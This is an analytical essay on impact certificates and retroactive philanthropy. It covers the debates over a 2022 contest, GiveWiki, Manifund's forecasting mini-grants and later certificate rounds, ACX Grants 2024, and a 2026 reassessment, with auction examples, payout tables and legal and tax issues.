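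Central control works well for a small contest. In a larger market, shutting down would wipe out holdings that people had spent time and money on, so Ofer expected operators to hesitate, especially if they owned certificates themselves. The team suggested closing gradually and letting people export their records. Ofer objected that another group could then use those records to restart the market without the safeguards.

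Ofer had also recommended banning posts about AI and biological risks from the contest, because nobody could reliably tell which ones were safe. The team kept both subjects and asked for AI safety research that didn't increase capabilities. Christie considered accepting the recommendation but hoped to see well-known posts about AI risk on the market.

### Companies and prizes have the same problem

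Some defenders argued that the critics were holding impact markets to an unusually high standard. Austin Chen of Manifold Markets, which shared ownership of the certificates bought in the contest, pointed out that for-profit companies already reward risky behavior, and that the final buyers in an impact market at least want to do good. Another commenter compared the zero floor to limited liability, which stops shareholders from losing more than they invested. Societies accept limited liability because too few people would otherwise start companies.

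The reply was that companies usually expand if they do well and close if they don't, and that people they harm can sue, but a single piece of research can have lasting effects even if its authors never do anything else. Ofer added that impact markets would reward activities that companies have no reason to fund, such as publishing a list of the most dangerous experiments in virology. In 2026, *What happened to impact markets?* suggested that charitable founders could set up companies and sell ordinary shares. That would avoid the need for certificates, but share prices can't fall below zero either.

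Drescher made a similar comparison with prizes, which also pay nothing for harmful work and have not routinely caused disasters. Anyone with money and a social media following can already offer one. Ofer thought the delay before evaluation mattered. Judges who read a post a month after publication know little more than its author did, so they come close to judging its ex ante value, whereas an investor in an impact market might wait years for a lucky outcome. Drescher expected to pay after a year or two, which falls between these cases.

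These replies show that the zero floor is a common problem, but they don't remove it, and it is the critics' strongest premise. The critics' claim about the most generous buyer holds for an open market with resale, but is much weaker when one funder pays under published rules. Hindsight bias and the founders' conflict of interest are reasonable concerns, but the contest could test neither because it had no seed investors and only small sums were at stake.

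An impact market could fund some harmful projects and still do more good than harm. One commenter asked for a comparison of the two, and Ofer answered that a project funded only because the market exists is more likely than usual to be harmful, since ordinary funders passed it over. But funders also miss good projects because they never hear of them, and the market was meant to find those. Nobody had figures for either group. The team used its own model, described in *A fresh FAQ on GiveWiki and impact markets generally* (2023), to estimate that impact markets would make funding between 60 and 11,000 times as efficient, but thought the range was probably too high.

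### From certificates to GiveWiki

The market ran out of prospective buyers before it was large enough to test these arguments. *A fresh FAQ on impact markets* (2023) reports that several months of outreach had interested only two funders, one of them Alexander, and that both soon lost most of their funding because it was tied to the Future Fund. Without a firm prospect of payment, few project founders wanted to define their plans and contributors precisely enough to issue a certificate. US law also allowed only accredited investors, who have to meet tests such as a high income, to trade certificates, and working out the rules for the United States alone could easily cost more than $100,000 in legal fees.

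The team therefore dropped certificates and turned to AI safety, the field that Ofer had wanted to exclude. They called the new platform AI Safety Impact Markets and then renamed it GiveWiki. Donors registered their past donations, and evaluators later judged the projects those donors had supported. Donors scored higher the more they gave, the earlier they gave relative to others, and the better the project did. Projects backed by high-scoring donors then moved up the list. The team explained in *AI Safety Impact Markets (now GiveWiki)* that this would let donors who were busy earning money draw on the knowledge of donors who knew the researchers.

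A score can also be negative, unlike a certificate's price. The team asked evaluators to consider how much they would pay to undo a harmful project, so a donor who had backed one could lose points. This partly solves distribution mismatch, but only for donors who care about their score. Someone with no record to protect could still gamble on reaching the top of the ranking, where the team hoped funders would offer prizes. The team also planned to eventually turn the scores into tradable credits, whose price, like a certificate's, could not have fallen below zero.

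By late 2023, GiveWiki listed 106 projects. In *Regrant up to $600,000 with GiveWiki*, the team counted about 50 donors who wanted to use its recommendations, with combined budgets of $614,401. The total later reached $700,000, but this was money donors might give rather than money the site had moved. The team told prospective users that registering their donations might let them redirect some of the $614,401, probably less than 10% (about $61,000).

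The third round of evaluations, in late 2023, showed how much work this kind of judgment takes. The team recruited ten evaluators, but some ran out of time, and only two outputs, such as papers or events, received more than two evaluations. The team gave up on scoring individual outputs and used the evaluators' ratings of whole projects instead. The research organization FAR AI came first of 21. Drescher reported that the top three donors in the complete ranking were the investor Jaan Tallinn, the foundation Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, whose public grants she had imported, so the ranking had not yet put an unknown donor with unusual judgment at the top.

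GiveWiki has no clear end date, and its team does not seem to have announced that it was closing. In December 2025, Drescher's Forum profile still described her as cofounder and said the company behind GiveWiki was looking for investment.

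## The 2023 forecasting mini-grants

In February 2023, Scott Alexander and the prediction-market company Manifold Markets announced a certificate round with seed investors, which the 2022 Forum contest had lacked. They limited it to forecasting, a subject Alexander felt qualified to judge. According to Manifund's review of 2023, he wanted a low-stakes test before using certificates in his main grants program. Austin Chen and Rachel Weinberg built the first version of Manifund's website for the round in less than two weeks.

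### Alexander's design choices

Alexander had worked through the practical decisions a year earlier in *Impact Markets*. The simplest option is to sell each project as a single certificate, but then one investor has to cover the whole cost. Dividing the certificate into shares lets people with less money invest, but the project may then raise too little to go ahead. Suppose a malaria charity needs $500,000 for a factory and $500,000 to make medicine there. If it sells only $400,000 of shares, it can't finish the factory, and the first investors have paid for nothing. Alexander therefore preferred Kickstarter's arrangement, in which investors pledge money and pay only if the pledges reach a minimum.

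Projects that could use more than their minimum funding raise another problem. Suppose a $1 million plan for Senegal will produce $5 million in benefits, while a $9 million extension to the rest of West Africa will produce none. If the charity funds both by selling identical shares, an investor who puts $1 million into the first plan gets a tenth of the shares and receives $500,000, losing half the stake despite having judged both plans correctly. Alexander suggested selling separate shares in the extension.

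He also considered how the retroactive funder should buy shares, since a lone buyer who negotiates with each investor can play them off against one another. Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, had proposed that the funder set one value for the whole project and buy any share at that valuation.

| Decision | Alexander's view in 2022 | The 2023 round |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the certificate | Divisible shares, with a minimum before any money moves | The same |
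| Founders' shares | Undecided | Founders could keep some, but sold everything by default |
| Opening price | Undecided between a fixed price and an auction | An auction |
| Final buyer | A few very large funders | One pot of $20,000 to $40,000 |
| Final price | Each funder's own decision | One value per project, which applied to every share |
| Investors | Fairly ordinary people with high incomes | Accredited investors |

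### Manifund's auction

When everyone can see that a project is good, whoever buys first at a fixed opening price gets the gain, whereas in an auction the founder gets it.

In Manifund's version, each bid consists of a sum and a valuation. A bid of $1,000 at a $10,000 valuation is an offer to buy a tenth of the certificate. Manifund accepts bids from the highest valuation down until they cover all the shares, and every successful bidder then buys at the lowest accepted valuation.

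| Sum bid | Valuation | Running total | Share received |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | 1/6 |
| $3,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | 1/2 |
| $2,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | 1/3 |
| $3,000 | $5,000 | Not needed | None |

At a valuation of $6,000, the first three bids exactly cover the certificate. The top bidder pays $1,000 for a sixth of it, but was willing to accept a tenth. The team receives $6,000, $1,000 more than it needed.

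If the only bids were $2,000 and $3,000, both at a $10,000 valuation, they would meet the minimum and buy half the certificate. The other half would stay on sale at the same valuation. Two $2,000 bids at a $5,000 valuation would fall short of the minimum, so nobody would pay and the project would get nothing. Because each bid buys a fixed percentage, later buyers can't shrink an earlier investor's stake as they do in the West African example.

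Founders also set a minimum valuation, which mattered a lot in a market with few investors. A lone bidder could offer just the minimum, and a founder who set it too high could get no bids, both of which happened in 2023.

### Securities law and taxes

Only accredited investors could buy certificates because, as a lawyer told Alexander, US law treats them as unregistered securities. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants*, investors needed a net worth above $1 million or an income of at least $200,000 in each of the past two years ($300,000 for a married couple). Alexander wrote that supporters of impact markets had sought clear legal guidance for years before lawyers told the Future Fund that such markets were legal with this restriction. He didn't fully trust their opinion because he thought they worked for FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had since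 collapsed. He decided to go ahead anyway and to refund up to $20,000 if the government told him to stop.

Investors could not claim a tax deduction for buying certificates. In the comments on the results at Astral Codex Ten, a reader with a marginal tax rate of about 50% explained that giving $1,000 to a charity costs them $500 after tax, whereas a $1,000 certificate costs the full $1,000. The certificate has to return $500 on average to be as cheap a way of supporting good work.

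Another reader proposed letting investors deduct their stake and pay capital gains tax on everything they got back. Alexander thought people would abuse this. Someone could put a year's income into certificates for a homeless shelter whose results never vary, receive the same sum back from a funder, and pay tax at about 20% instead of 35%. On $100,000, they would save $15,000 without giving anything away.

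A tax authority might also question why funders that are charities were paying profits to investors. Alexander knew of no precedent. For the next round, in March 2024, Astral Codex Ten announced different terms, under which anyone could invest and take a tax deduction for the stake but could spend the proceeds only on other charitable projects.

### Whether founders should profit

Alexander called himself extremely split on whether founders should get rich. Suppose a malaria project costs $1 million, and its founder raises the money by selling half of the certificate. If the project turns out to be worth $5 million, the founder can sell the other half for $2.5 million. That prospect might persuade a talented person to start a charity instead of a company.

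But that money comes out of what funders could spend on other beneficiaries. One reviewer of Alexander's draft mentioned an excellent AI safety researcher who earns an ordinary six-figure salary but whom large foundations might consider worth $10 million a year. Under a successful impact market, funders might have to pay more than ten times as much for the same work. This objection is good when the researcher would do the work anyway, but weaker when they are choosing between a safety group and a much better-paid job at an AI company.

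If founders can't profit, the surplus goes to the fastest investors rather than back to the funder. Alexander sketched a compromise in which investors compete by accepting smaller shares. One might offer the $1 million for 25% of the malaria project, and another might offer it for 21%. If the project is later worth $5 million, the 21% share brings in $1.05 million. The founder keeps the other 79% but agrees never to sell it. Founders have little reason to bargain hard for shares they can't sell, so Alexander suggested adding a small bonus. He called this a hack and said he hated all the options.

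The mini-grants left the choice to each founder. Will Howard was building Manifolio, which tells users of Manifold's prediction markets how much to bet, given their own estimate of the probability. In *A tool for making well-sized (Kelly-optimal) bets on Manifold*, Howard wrote that he had already started and that the funding was solely an incentive. He sold 75% of the certificate for $4,000 and kept the rest. Six months later he reported on Manifund that he had spent about $50.

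### What the round paid

Alexander originally planned to spend $20,000, or three times what investors had put in if that was less, and to divide it in proportion to the projects' values. For example, if he spent the full $20,000, three projects worth $70,000, $20,000 and $10,000 would receive $14,000, $4,000 and $2,000. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Update* reported that an anonymous donor offered another $20,000 in March. Alexander would accept it only if there was enough good work to fund.

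Investors funded 18 projects, and the founders had about six months to work on them. Five judges, including Alexander and Chen, then put a dollar value on each project. Alexander dropped the proportional formula and offered to buy every certificate at the judges' median. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* (2023) reports that investors had spent $33,220, the medians totaled $21,125, and only one project had made money for its investors. Alexander and Chen then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked, which brought the total to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three.

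| Project | Investors paid | Share bought | Final price of the whole | Investors received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Maryland course | $300 | 100% | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| OPTIC, a student forecasting tournament (largest investor only) | $3,306 | 66% | $9,200 | $6,072 |
| Manifolio | $4,000 | 75% | $7,000 | $5,250 |
| Study of superforecasters' long-term predictions | $3,000 | Almost 100% | $2,000 | $2,000 |

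(The payments that Alexander reported for Manifolio imply a price of $9,200. Manifund lists $7,000, and the higher figure can't be right, because the listed prices would then add up to more than $31,125.)

Investors received less than the full $31,125, because some of it was for shares that founders had kept. The founders of OPTIC and Manifolio were due about $3,800. If everyone sold, investors recovered at most about $27,400, a loss of at least 18%. On the 17 projects other than the Maryland course, they recovered at most 60% of their money.

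If three of 18 equal investments succeed, each success has to return six times its stake for the group to break even. OPTIC returned 1.8 times its stake and Manifolio 1.3 times. The course returned 25 times, but on a stake of only $300.

Investors could also lose money when a founder delivered what they had promised. The superforecaster study became a paper using 25,000 forecasts, but its investors lost a third of their stake. Other founders delivered little. One, who had raised $540 for a project on interpretable forecasting with AI, had released none of the promised code, models, data or paper by the time of judging. The founder admitted in the comments that they had overestimated how much working time the money would buy.

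### The university course

Max Morawski planned to teach workshops on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. Benjamin Cosman bought the whole certificate for $300. Morawski hoped for about ten students, but he reported on the project's Manifund page, *Provide rationality/EA education at University of Maryland*, that by September he was teaching two classes of roughly thirty.

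Alexander tried to estimate the project's value. If Morawski taught 60 students a year for three years and 5% became committed effective altruists, there would be nine, about half of whom would have found the movement anyway. Of the other four or so, one might pledge a tenth of their lifetime income and another might have a good career at a useful institution, and each could plausibly generate $100,000 in charitable value. Alexander suggested $100,000 for the whole project, although his figures add up to $200,000. Most judges chose between $5,000 and $10,000.

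One reader complained that such numbers were arbitrary. Alexander replied that every grantmaker has this problem, and that after six months he at least knew the students had come. But the course's value depended almost entirely on what those students would do years later. Chen gave the course a low value because it had little to do with forecasting.

Cosman made $7,200. Morawski, who had spent about $1,000, most of it his own, was due nothing from the sale. If he had kept half the certificate and sold Cosman the other half for the same $300, he would have received $3,750. Alexander invited him to ask for his expenses back, which amounts to an ordinary retroactive grant. A commenter suggested that every founder should sell a fixed 75%, with the auction setting only the price. This would have prevented Morawski from selling the whole certificate out of inexperience, and Manifund's team liked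 the idea.

### The Base Rate Times

Marcel van Diemen wanted to build a website that presented prediction-market odds in the style of a newspaper. He valued the project at $20,000, but nobody invested. He built it with his own money, and the judges decided it was worth $6,000.

Alexander counted this against certificates, arguing that in a normal grants round van Diemen could have asked for his costs and received up to $6,000. An investor replied in the comments that the market had worked correctly, since anyone who bought at $20,000 would have lost 70%. The investor is right about the price, and whether a grantmaker would have funded the proposal is also far from certain. Chen recalled in *Austin's Scores*, his judging notes, that it had looked to him like a scam or an overly grandiose vision.

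The rules are easier to criticize than the investors' decisions. Only projects that had raised money in the auction could sell their certificates at the end, so van Diemen got nothing for work that the judges valued above almost everything they paid for. The *Forecasting Grants Judgment Form* has 20 entries because it includes two unfunded projects, the Base Rate Times and one on forecasting and a proposed AI safety treaty. A founder who needs no investors should be able to keep the whole certificate and sell it later, and Chen said he would allow this in future.

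### Devansh Mehta's certificate market

Devansh Mehta was building his own impact market, for investigative journalism in India, with certificates on a blockchain. It was unfinished in September. Four of the five judges valued it fairly low, and the median valuation was $1,000. The fifth, Marcus Abramovitch, valued it at $50,000, more than twice what the others had assigned to all 18 projects together.

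Abramovitch said he judged what a result was worth and ignored what it would have cost to produce, which is also why he gave many projects nothing. He saw a 5% to 10% chance that Mehta's market would be worth more than $1 million. Chen called $50,000 crazy for some design mock-ups and connecting code, but then admitted a 5% chance of $1 million sounded reasonable. He still objected that this was a forecast, but judges had been instructed to consider what an unfinished project's current state suggested about its future, which involves forecasting.

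One enthusiastic judge barely affects a median. If the other four judges had all said $1,000, an average would have given Mehta $10,800. Alexander felt that the round had failed Mehta, because certificates were supposed to spare funders from predicting the future. He offered Mehta and the main investor a choice between $1,000 immediately and a later sale at whatever the finished project was worth, up to $10,000. Ignoring smaller successes, waiting was worth more on average only if the chance of earning the maximum was above 10%. Because of the cap, even someone who shared Abramovitch's estimate of a 5% to 10% chance of a million-dollar success would have had little reason to wait.

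### Alexander's score of 4 out of 10

Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10, Chen gave it 6, and Manifund's review of the year gave it 7. An investor whose $2,000 had shrunk to $1,489 gave it 9. Alexander was pleased that the market had run, that some good projects had received money and that nobody had found a way to cheat. He marked it down mainly because he and Chen disagreed with the investors' choices, and he called this disagreement "pretty damning" for a system meant to fund what the final buyers value.

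His main example was a project to subsidize prediction markets on the betting site Polymarket. It attracted about $8,000, almost a quarter of all the money invested, and the judges couldn't see what it added to the markets already there. But Chen pointed out that $7,400 of that money came from a relative of the founder, which makes it a poor test of what outside investors would choose.

The other investors had little information about what the judges wanted. Alexander didn't plan to choose the judges until September, and the size of the pot was uncertain by a factor of two. Domenic Denicola, the largest investor in OPTIC, asked afterwards for clearer rules on these points. One reader suggested that funders publish a short first impression of each project before the auction. Alexander answered that his main program had received about 500 applications, and that commenting on them all would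 take longer than judging them in the usual way. That is a fair answer for a large program, but commenting on about 20 projects would have taken little time.

Many investors weren't trying very hard to make money, either. Denicola was content to lose some, and the investor who scored the round at 9 had willingly overspent because it was for charity. Investors put in more than the pot even though Alexander had warned that they would lose money on average if they did. Their losses are therefore weak evidence of how well profit-seeking investors would choose.

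Chen's notes contain the little evidence there is on whether investors picked projects better than the funder would have. He attributed almost all the value to OPTIC, Manifolio and the Base Rate Times. Only OPTIC had struck him as very promising when he first read the proposals, whereas the investors funded both OPTIC and Manifolio. Even so, he doubted that the investors had picked well. He thought Alexander had chosen better projects in an earlier grants round, though that round had offered much larger sums. Nobody recorded in March which proposals the judges would have funded, so there is no proper comparison.

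Several problems came from having one buyer, a small budget and a short deadline. A reader calculated that if each judge had bought separately with enough money, nine of the 18 projects would have made a profit, compared with one at the judges' median valuations. But separate buyers would also let the most optimistic one set the price, which makes harmful gambles attractive. Another reader observed that early payment steers investors toward projects with quick results, and that work on existential risks needs to be paid for much later. Six months would be too short for most AI safety research.

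Chen had conflicting roles because so few people were involved. He had invested in Manifolio, judged it, and helped fund the final payments, and the tool was also useful to his own company. Alexander decided not to worry, since Chen was still giving away more than he gained. That may be true, but Manifolio was one of the two projects whose prices Chen and Alexander raised above the median, and its investors, including Chen, would otherwise have lost money. A larger market would need a rule against such overlapping roles.

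Other problems would remain in a bigger market. Chen noticed that how much money a project had raised and how long it had taken influenced him, and he thought any of his valuations could be wrong by a factor of two. One judge recalled that the judges' scores had an average correlation of about 0.4 and considered this fairly good, but investors would still have to guess which judges' views would prevail. If valuations drift toward what projects cost, investors can't earn enough from successes to cover their losses on failures.

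Alexander was uneasy about paying investors much more than they had put in, because he would feel ripped off. A reader objected that a funder should be delighted when $21,000 of value costs only $1,000 to produce. Alexander replied that most of these projects would probably have happened without the market, and that he could have paid for them at cost with grants. He hoped later rounds would lead to new projects, and he planned to ask established charities to consider buying certificates on the same terms as their ordinary grants.

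## Manifund's later certificate rounds and its 2026 reassessment

Manifund started four more certificate rounds in 2023, one of them while the forecasting founders were still working. It varied the subject, the investors and the way judges valued results. Manifund did not conclude from any of the rounds that certificates led to better funding decisions. In the largest round, ACX Grants 2024, the promised buyers do not seem to have paid anyone.

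### Two essay contests

Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) lists the six entries that shared $225,000 for new thinking about when advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. The prizes ranged from $25,000 to $50,000. While the contest was open, Manifund let authors sell shares of any prize they might win. Austin Chen and Rachel Weinberg (2023) announced the scheme in *Manifund x AI Worldviews*, mainly as a way for authors to hedge. An author with a 5% chance at each of the three prize levels would win $5,625 on average. Selling 20% of the essay at a valuation of $5,000 brings in $1,000 whether or not the essay wins, and the author keeps 80% of any prize.

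Manifund offered $50 for 5% of every good-faith entry, valuing each essay at $1,000. An author who thought their essay had more than a 2% chance of winning a $50,000 prize would expect to lose money by accepting. Authors issued certificates for only five essays, none of which won. Manifund's *AI Worldviews* account still holds certificates for seven essays whose authors never claimed them.

Manifund's review of 2023 gave this round 2 out of 10. Manifund had approached Open Philanthropy too late to arrange an official partnership, and most of the authors it contacted declined. It also wondered whether certificates suit essays at all, since the investment comes after the work. Investment that late can't fund the writing, but knowing beforehand that they can sell might still encourage people to enter. Chen and Weinberg also let authors describe an unwritten essay and collect offers for it.

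The next essay contest had an official partner, ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. ChinaTalk offered $6,000 in prizes for bold predictions about China's future, and Manifold paid its staff to organize and promote the contest. Manifund had expected 50 to 100 submissions but lists only nine on its site. In spring 2024, Manifund reported that the certificates had confused contestants and attracted no investors. So the lack of a partner can't have been the first contest's only problem. However, Manifund admitted that ChinaTalk was only its third priority at the time, and $6,000 in prizes gave speculators little to compete for.

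### The Manifold Community Fund

From late 2023 to February 2024, Manifold bought work that helped its own prediction-market site. Few buyers could judge results more easily, since Manifold only had to decide what the work was worth to itself. Manifund's *Manifold Community Fund* page listed rough prices of $2 for each new user, $300 for a high-quality blog post, and $100 for programming that would have taken a Manifold engineer an hour. The budget was up to $30,000. Founders could win prizes even if they had raised nothing from investors, a rule under which the Base Rate Times would have received money in the forecasting round.

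Manifold offered to buy certificates once a month instead of once at the end. Each offer valued only the work done so far, but the certificate also covered later work. If a podcast had been worth $1,000 to the company by January and would be worth another $2,000 by mid-February, anyone who sold its certificate for $1,000 in January would give up the later $2,000. Nobody accepted an offer until the last round. Founders found the judges' comments useful, but Manifund learned that evaluation "takes a long time and isn't that fun". Fewer Manifold staff took part each month, and the final valuations came a month late.

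Manifund also tried an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price so that traders don't have to wait for someone to trade with. The program needed an initial stock of shares and cash, which pushed up the opening valuations. Traders could not sell short, so people who thought a project was overpriced could lower its price only by selling shares they already owned. Manifund judged that every project in the market was overpriced.

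A third change replaced the auction with a sum chosen by the founder, which was both the minimum and the maximum a project could raise. A founder who asked for $2,000 got nothing if investors would put in only $1,500, and one who asked for $500 couldn't raise more. Manifund had hoped this would be simpler, but it confused people more than the auction had.

Manifold paid $16,000 to 12 projects. The best ones had received no upfront money from investors, so Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked as well. That seems right for small projects by enthusiasts, who can afford to work first and get paid later, but a safety team that needs salaries and computing time usually can't.

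### ACX Grants 2024

Scott Alexander's main grants program received 351 proposals for its 2024 round. He and his advisers funded 33 for a total of $1.35 million. Applicants they turned down could offer certificates instead. About 140 projects qualified and had expressed interest, but Astral Codex Ten reported that only 44 had completed the paperwork when the market opened in March. The number later rose to 53, according to Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* page.

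By spring, investors had put a total of about $50,000 into 12 projects, bringing each up to its minimum funding. The projects' combined valuation was about $200,000, so investors owned roughly a quarter of them and would break even if retroactive funders later valued all 12 at about $200,000 in total.

Five funders agreed to consider buying certificates. Two of them, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, support work on risks from advanced AI. The others were the Animal Welfare Fund, the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund and Alexander's own next grants round. Manifund estimated that its philanthropic partners gave away between $5 million and $33 million a year in all, far more than the forecasting round's single pot of at most $40,000. But it announced no fixed sum for certificates, and Alexander said certificates would have to compete with new applications.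 He warned that most projects had only one or two likely buyers among the five.

### A price based on the grant that might have been

The funders were supposed to treat a finished project like a grant proposal that was certain to succeed. In Astral Codex Ten's *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)*, Alexander gives the example of an AI safety conference for which the Long-Term Future Fund would have granted $20,000, believing it had a 50% chance of going well. If an investor pays for the conference and it does go well, the fund buys the certificate for $40,000. In general, if a funder would have granted G to a project with a probability p of success, it pays

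P = G/p.

The funder pays this with probability p, so it spends G on average, the same as if it had made the grant. An investor who covers a cost of G and is no better than the funder at predicting success breaks even only if payment after success is certain and immediate. The price doesn't compensate investors for the wait or for the risk that the funder changes its mind, so they have to predict success better than the funder by enough to cover both.

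The rule doesn't cover projects the funder would have refused, yet every proposal that went to the market was one Alexander had declined to fund. Commenters on Manifund's announcement of the market discussed this problem at length. One imagined Alice, who needs $1 for a project certain to produce $10 of value, and Bob, who needs $10 for a project that the funder gives a 1% chance of producing $100. Bob's project looks worth only $1 in advance, so the funder rejects it. An investor with better information pays for it, and it succeeds.

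| Project | Cost | Funder's estimate of success | Value if it succeeds | Payment based on the grant | Payment based on the full value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's | $1 | 100% | $10 | $1 | $10 |
| Bob's | $10 | 1% | $100 | $0 | $100 |

A payment based on the grant works for Alice but gives Bob's investor nothing, even though the market exists to find projects like Bob's. A payment based on full value rewards that investor, but it also means paying $10 for Alice's $1 project, and it leaves the funder no better off than if neither project had existed. The commenter called the pricing idea incoherent and worried that investors would feel misled. The reply was that the funder should pay $100 for Bob's project, though each funder might handle such cases differently.

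Alexander had already moved to the second method in his March explanation. In his example, he refuses to give $50,000 to a campaign for an animal rights law in Norway because he expects it to fail. Two investors fund it instead, and the law passes. An animal charity then buys the certificate for $75,000, the most it would have spent to get such a law, so each investor makes a 50% profit. The campaign's original chance of success does not affect the price.

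One participant defended the market by arguing that Alexander had already had first pick and had passed over these projects, so investors could profit only by predicting his later opinion better than he had. This largely answers the complaint about Alice in Alexander's own case, because he would normally have funded her at the start. The defense is weaker for the other four funders, who may never have had the chance to fund these projects cheaply.

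Another commenter, who had discussed the design with Alexander at length, thought launching the market was better than continuing to debate it. But they warned that if a theoretically unsound design failed, nobody could tell whether the problem was that design or impact markets in general.

Alexander added that he would not buy any certificate he valued at less than half its starting price, to avoid many tiny transactions. If investors value a project at $20,000 and he later thinks it is worth $9,000, they get nothing from him instead of 45% of their money. This is a reasonable way to save a judge's time, but investors get nothing for such partial successes unless another funder buys the certificates.

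### The AI safety projects

Alexander expected AI safety proposals to end up on the market more often than others because he was reluctant to fund them himself. He found them difficult to judge and had conflicts of interest. He still made a few direct grants in the field, including one to Apart Research, which supports new AI safety researchers. For the market, he promised to screen out projects that might do severe harm and to encourage the final buyers to refuse anything that had looked harmful at the start. Such refusals were also the main safeguard in the 2022 contest.

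In the end, very little AI safety work raised money. Manifund and a page of bets, Manifold's *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding*, name ten successful projects between them. Only AI Safety Tokyo, a study group that introduces people in Japan to the field, was plainly an AI safety project. Three others had some connection to it:

- a public online version of the Turing test, in which people try to tell a chatbot from a human, and which Chen thought relevant to research on deception by AI systems
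- a YouTube series with one planned episode on AI risk
- a plan to give students in Bangalore copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which has led some readers to AI safety research.

None of the ten was technical AI safety research. A proposal to study the economic disruption that artificial general intelligence might cause did not reach its funding minimum.

AI Safety Tokyo was also selling work it had already done. Its founder had paid for the first year out of pocket, partly because of visa problems, and wanted to recover the money. The group held 47 weekly meetings that year, with an average of seven people, and reported that at least four professionals or academics had become seriously involved in the field. The founder noted that other funders paid university group organizers at least $60,000 a year, and tried to estimate how likely the group had been to succeed.

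The formula's price depends on what counts as success. The founder put the chance of surviving the first year at 96%, the chance of attracting anyone beyond immediate friends at 50%, and the chance of doing as well as the group actually did at 20%. Dividing $60,000 by these figures gives prices of $62,500, $120,000 and $300,000. The founder admitted making up the 20% figure. The $300,000 price is also too high in principle, because the formula assigns no value to lesser outcomes, and a group that only survives and meets each week still has some value. A funder would have to settle such questions before the formula could give a useful price.

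### Whether anyone was paid

Manifund planned to send the founders' reports to all the retroactive funders at the end of 2024. Each funder would set a value for each project and offer to buy certificates at that price. Alexander's next grants round, which was supposed to be one of the buyers, did not announce its results until autumn 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) lists 42 new grants, but Alexander writes that he hasn't "gotten to the impact certificates yet" and will announce those results later.

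There seems to be no public record of a payment by any of the five funders. *Manifund*, an online index of Astral Codex Ten's posts about the platform up to January 2026, includes no announcement of one. A later progress report from AI Safety Tokyo describes two international conferences and a second year of seminars but doesn't mention any retroactive payment.

Waiting an extra year hurts investors much less than doubting whether they will be paid at all. The delay therefore does the most damage to the next market, because investors there will remember it and have more reason to doubt they will be paid.

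### Few investors and $500 budgets

Manifund was already disappointed in spring 2024, before any payment was due. Alexander had taken the obviously good projects, so investors had to choose among those with less obvious merits. This adverse selection was partly deliberate, since certificates save a funder money only on projects whose merits are in doubt. But investors need expertise to find the good ones, and few people with it took part.

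The projects also had little in common, so an investor might have to compare a lawsuit over chickens with a book on education and guess which of five funders would want either. Manifund had told founders only to aim for the funders' goals. It also brought back the auction, which confused both founders and investors. A project to build mosquito-killing drones, which already had a direct grant, went viral and collected more than $2,500 in ordinary donations from ten people, but none of the certificates attracted that kind of attention.

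Halfway through the round, Manifund invited people to apply for $500 budgets to invest on a donor's behalf. It received 26 applications within days and approved 24. The donor, Anton Makiievskyi, funded all the budgets and gave one participant another $5,000 after reading his comments. He provided about $17,000 in total, equal to roughly a third of everything invested in the market.

Manifund called the trial a huge success. Participants wrote thoughtful comments and gave founders detailed feedback. The 17 who answered a survey rated their enjoyment 3.8 out of 5 on average. But most projects needed far more than $500, so participants had to find others to back the same project, and they had little time to do so. Some found the rules extremely confusing. Others strongly disliked being asked to seek a profit, even though they could only give it away.

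This was closer to regranting than to an impact market. A donor supplied the money and bore the losses, so the people choosing projects risked nothing of their own. Certificates are supposed to show who has good judgment by making bad investors poorer, but here a bad investor would lose only the chance to direct more of Makiievskyi's money. The best evidence of good judgment was the quality of someone's comments, and Makiievskyi acted on it before any project had finished.

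After these rounds, Manifund wrote that it was less excited about certificates than before and still hadn't found a case where they improved funding decisions. It turned most of its attention to regranting and other programs.

### The 2026 verdict

In 2026, Chen proposed a session on the future of impact markets at a conference whose speakers included Christiano and Alexander, but nobody signed up. Chen concluded that Manifund's original plan to prove the idea through small tests had not worked. Few people can assess an early project the way a good startup investor would, and when the sums are small, the gains don't justify the complications.

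Chen still considered impact markets the best way known to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale, and thought language models might make unusual projects cheaper to price. The sums may soon be larger too, as Manifund's *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* anticipates an unprecedented amount of money from share sales at Anthropic and OpenAI and from OpenAI's foundation. Chen's claim about scale is plausible, since judging a $500,000 project needn't take 100 times as long as judging a $5,000 one. But none of Manifund's rounds was large enough to test it, and larger rounds alone would not have made the 2024 funders pay on time.

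Manifund now plans demonstrations with imaginary dollars. It would publish its calculations of what funders and charities have achieved, and hope that donors come to trust them. This would let it practice valuation, which exhausted Manifold's judges, without spending much money, but it avoids the harder problem of getting a foundation to spend real money on finished work.

### Ordinary companies instead of certificates

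Chen also suggested that impact markets could provide many of their benefits without certificates. The founders of a charitable project could set up an ordinary company or a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Small nonprofit funders, such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, would buy shares early. If the work went well, a large funder such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) could pay the company a prize, buy its results, or invest at a higher valuation and let the early shareholders sell. Company law already covers ownership, so nobody would have to invent new rules for it.

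This can work when a safety organization has customers. Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims their developers didn't intend, and has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. Manifund estimates that Apollo's public benefit corporation raised about $20 million in 2026. Manifund's regrantors supported Apollo in 2023, and Manifund counts the result as a roughly tenfold return in impact. If those early donors had held shares, they might also have made a financial return that they could donate again.

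Much safety research has nothing comparable to sell. Suppose a team spends $100,000 to find out whether a common training method teaches language models to hide their aims, and publishes the answer. Every AI company can use the result without paying, so the team's only possible income is a prize from a large funder. The team's shares, like a certificate, are worth whatever people expect that prize to be. Incorporating doesn't shorten the wait or make payment more certain, so investors need as large a payment for a success as they would with certificates.

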